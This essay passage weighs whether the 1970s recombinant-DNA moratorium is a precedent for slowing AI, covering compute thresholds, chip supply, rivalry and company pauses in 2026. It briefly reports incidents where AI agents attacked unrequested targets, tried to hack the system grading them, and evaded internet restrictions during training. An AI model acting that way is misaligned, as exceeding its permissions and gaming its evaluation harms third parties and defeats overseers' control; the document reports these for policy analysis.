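This is hard to reconcile with a text that contains the word "prohibition". A halt that lasts until people meet certain conditions is a moratorium in an ordinary sense of the word. Perhaps he meant that little existing work would have to stop. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi expected that a reasonable version would not substantially affect AI development for the next few years. Russell's comment also covers only the safety condition. Public support is a separate condition, which a company could not meet by proving that its system was safe.

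The two conditions are very similar to those that the organizers of the 2015 gene-editing summit set for altering the germline, so the statement resembles the germline restraint much more closely than the pause letter did. Russell's comment does not mention the biologists.

### Russell's position in 2026

In 2026 Russell talked mostly about competition. He had complained of an "arms race mentality" in Shanghai in July 2025, in an interview for Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*. In February 2026 he said he believed that the head of every major AI company "wants to disarm". Fortune (2026) reported that none could do so alone, because competitors would overtake their company and investors would remove them. Russell wanted governments to step in and called their failure to do so "a total dereliction of duty", according to Business Recorder's *AI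 ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

In May he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). He told the court that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

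In these remarks, Russell draws a comparison with arms control. If he is right about the pressure on the companies, their scientists are in a much worse position than the members of Berg's committee, who could defer their experiments without waiting for a government to make everyone else stop.

That July, many of those scientists said much the same in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

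Like the Berg letter, this appeal came from people doing the work, whereas the pause letter mostly did not. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them, and did not offer to defer anything themselves.

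## Does the example carry over to AI?

The tools those employees wanted would have to let a regulator tell which AI research to stop, and in 2019 Russell doubted that a regulator could. He was right about some research, but governments can now recognize other kinds quite easily.

### A large training run and a small experiment

Suppose a company trains a very large model while a researcher elsewhere tests a new training algorithm on eight rented chips. Legislators already define the company's kind of activity with a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold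 at 10^26, and the largest developers above it must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither law stops anyone from training a model, but a law that did could use the same definition.

A run of 10^26 operations is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. The run therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, but a developer would still need thousands of them, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. A government can start to identify who could carry out such a run by finding out who bought the chips.

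The researcher's eight chips, by contrast, perform 10^21 operations in just over three and a half days. That is one hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Russell's four features of germline alteration apply to the two activities quite differently:

| Feature of germline alteration | Training run above 10^26 operations | New algorithm on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can define and recognize it | Yes, by counting operations | No, since nobody knows in advance which ideas matter |
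| A ban would spare the rest of the field | Partly: most AI work uses far less computation, but one large model has many uses | No, since the same algorithm may improve almost any system |
| It needs special equipment and human subjects | Equipment yes, human subjects no | Neither |
| Regulators already watch it | Yes, in the EU and California | No |

So compute thresholds and the concentration of chip-making answer most of Russell's objection for the large run, but they don't answer it for the small experiment. The small experiment can also weaken control of the large run. If the new algorithm makes training ten times as efficient, a company can use 10^25 operations, on about 2,900 chips, to build a model that used to need 10^26, and stay below California's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more harmless models.

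One way to reach the smaller experiments is to limit a company's research as a whole. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on research into more capable AI. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. The cap would cover small experiments inside the large companies, but not the researcher with eight chips. Auditors would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which is again Russell's problem of separating the uses.

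In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on measuring the models themselves. The measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and developers would not cross the limits until people can understand and monitor AI better. This would pick up gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to the limit. Developers could fix that by measuring prediction per character of text.

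None of these measures stops someone from discovering a dangerous algorithm. They could still be enough as long as building a dangerous system with it still takes thousands of chips, but Russell's original objection will hold again if it ever takes only a few.

### Money and rivalry

Others who were at Asilomar support Berg's warning that regulation comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. In 2000 many of the conference's organizers returned for a workshop on whether their model still worked. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that participants thought it did not, partly because commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves.

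The members of Berg's committee had careers to think about, and Stanford soon applied for a patent, but public money funded most of their work and they had no product to sell. AI companies have far more at stake. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A seven-month halt like the biologists' could erase a company's whole lead over its American rivals and much or all of its lead over China.

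States were rivals in the 1970s too, and the biologists' restraint didn't change that. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that its scientists engineered pathogens to resist antibiotics. Creating new antibiotic resistance was the first item on the Berg letter's list of experiments to defer. When historians say that scientists universally observed the moratorium, they can only mean those who worked in the open.

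The best reply is that rivals can slow down if everyone has to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Berg's committee did not need anyone's permission to publish a letter, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

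A slowdown in one country might also slow its competitors. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them with less to copy. But this gains only limited time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

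Russell has said that investors would remove a chief executive who held back on AI while competitors did not. The first test of this prediction, a mild one, went against it. When Anthropic announced a training delay and other limits on 30 November 2026, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have judged that the measures would cost the company very little.

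Incentives are a serious reason to doubt that AI companies will voluntarily restrain themselves as the biologists did. They are a weaker argument against regulation, which exists largely because companies have reasons not to restrain themselves.

### Pausing in order to continue

The biologists wanted to get back to work. Their moratorium gave experts time to agree on the conditions for resuming, and the conference lifted it as soon as they did. It is therefore a much better precedent for safety rules than for a lasting halt.

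Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, wants something similar for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it enough for safety work to keep up. He thinks the pause Russell supported in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

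It is reasonable to ask what the time in any pause is for, and the biologists could answer. They had containment measures to design and a specific worry about *E. coli* that experiments could settle. Amodei is less fair to the pause letter, because its signatories also said what the time was for. They wanted shared safety rules, and Russell wanted governments to catch up, neither of which required a model capable of deception.

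Lifland disagrees with those who prefer a short pause. He wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. His larger aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and he doubts a year or two will be enough to learn how.

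If he is right, the recombinant DNA moratorium is the wrong part of Russell's example to cite. The restraint on germline alteration lasts until scientists and society meet certain conditions, however long that takes. But doctors who observe it give up one medical procedure that does not yet work reliably, while AI companies would give up the main thing they are trying to make.

### Was the moratorium needed?

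The recombinant bacteria turned out not to be dangerous, and some of the scientists who had called for caution decided they had made a mistake. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, was publicly attacking the restrictions by 1977. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, complained in *Science* that year that people were treating speculative hazards as if they were real. On this view, the biologists alarmed the public needlessly and then worked for years under rules that their own warnings had prompted. Someone who thinks fears about AI are equally speculative could take the episode as a warning against pausing.

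The usual reply is that a precaution cannot be judged by its outcome alone, just as a year without a fire does not show that fire insurance was a waste of money. Suppose *p* is the probability, on the evidence available in 1974, that the experiments would cause an epidemic, *r* is the share of that risk a pause would remove, *H* is the harm of the epidemic and *C* is the cost of waiting. Pausing was worthwhile if

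*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

The later discovery that the bacteria were harmless does not change which value of *p* was reasonable in 1974. If an epidemic would have been a million times as bad as a seven-month delay, a pause was worthwhile as long as *p* × *r* was above one in a million.

This is a sound defense of the moratorium, but with a large enough *H*, such as human extinction, the same formula would justify almost any halt. The argument therefore depends on whether *p* is more than a guess, and Watson and Cohen were really disputing *p*. The formula also supports the NIH rules less strongly than the moratorium, because the rules lasted much longer and cost more. Even after experts had agreed that the standard laboratory strain was harmless, the NIH took another 18 months to relax most of the containment levels.

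Berg's committee had no example of recombinant bacteria doing harm, whereas AI agents have already behaved dangerously. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident makes the worry about AI less hypothetical than the biologists' worry was, though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

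With AI, it may also be harder to discover that the worry is mistaken. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory and expect the result to hold for that strain. A test in which today's model behaves well is much weaker evidence about a more capable model next year. The most informative experiment would be to build the dangerous system, which is what people are trying to avoid.

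### Who decided what the danger was

At Asilomar, a group of mostly molecular biologists decided which risks of their own work to discuss. They chose laboratory safety and left out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. After a private meeting in Napa, California, which Berg had helped to organize, biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium on germline alteration. The science-policy scholar Hurlbut (2015) then returned to the history of Asilomar in *Limits of Responsibility*. In Blue and Hogan's summary, Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong" because it lets those who stand to profit from a technology decide what it is for, when people should decide that together. Under the model, experts tell the public about a danger when they are ready, and present their own solution with it.

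Blue and Hogan extend this criticism to the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and the pause letter. The 2017 conference was also by invitation, and they argue that its organizers were worse placed than Berg to speak for the public because they were wealthy people and institutions with financial interests in AI. They list prominent critics of the industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. They also complain that participants concentrated on speculative future dangers and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They name Russell as an adviser to the Future of Life Institute, which ran the conference.

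Part of this criticism has dated, because the incidents of 2026 make it harder to describe loss of control over AI as a distraction from real harms. The complaint about who sets the agenda does not depend on that description, and Karpf makes a version of it against Amodei. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

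Blue and Hogan report that Berg credited Asilomar's success to its narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. A meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering humans would probably not have produced containment rules in three and a half days. The public did get a say afterward, at least in Cambridge, where the review board of residents accepted the NIH rules with some additions. Their decision counts against the fear that ordinary people would have banned the research.

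Some later meetings had a broader range of participants. The workshop in 2000 included philosophers, historians and lawyers, and its participants wanted a wider range of people involved in future decisions. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 also included people from outside biology, and its participants discussed the use of AI in biotechnology.

Hurlbut's criticism only slightly weakens Russell's argument in *Human Compatible*, since scientists can show that restraint is possible even if they choose it undemocratically. The criticism is a stronger objection to the pause letter, whose signatories wanted AI laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules.

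### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

Two AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI was the first, in August. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were safe.

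The next pause came after an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September and reached a public chatbot service. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that the company then stopped training, evaluating and giving tools to its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

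Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as writing that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

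Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with its research. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. If companies kept waiting 14 days while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect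 is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that even a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants in law, would add 126 days, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for.

These decisions look more like Berg's choice in the winter of 1971 to suspend one experiment in his own laboratory than like the 1974 moratorium. In 1971, everyone else was free to continue. The Berg letter was addressed to scientists everywhere, and people from many laboratories then decided together how the work should resume. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and when to start again. Their competitors kept working, so a pause of several weeks at one company did not delay the field by several weeks.

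By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for something closer to a moratorium across the field. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems could become, with safeguards in place before each further step. Altman also described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover, if it had not already, how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.
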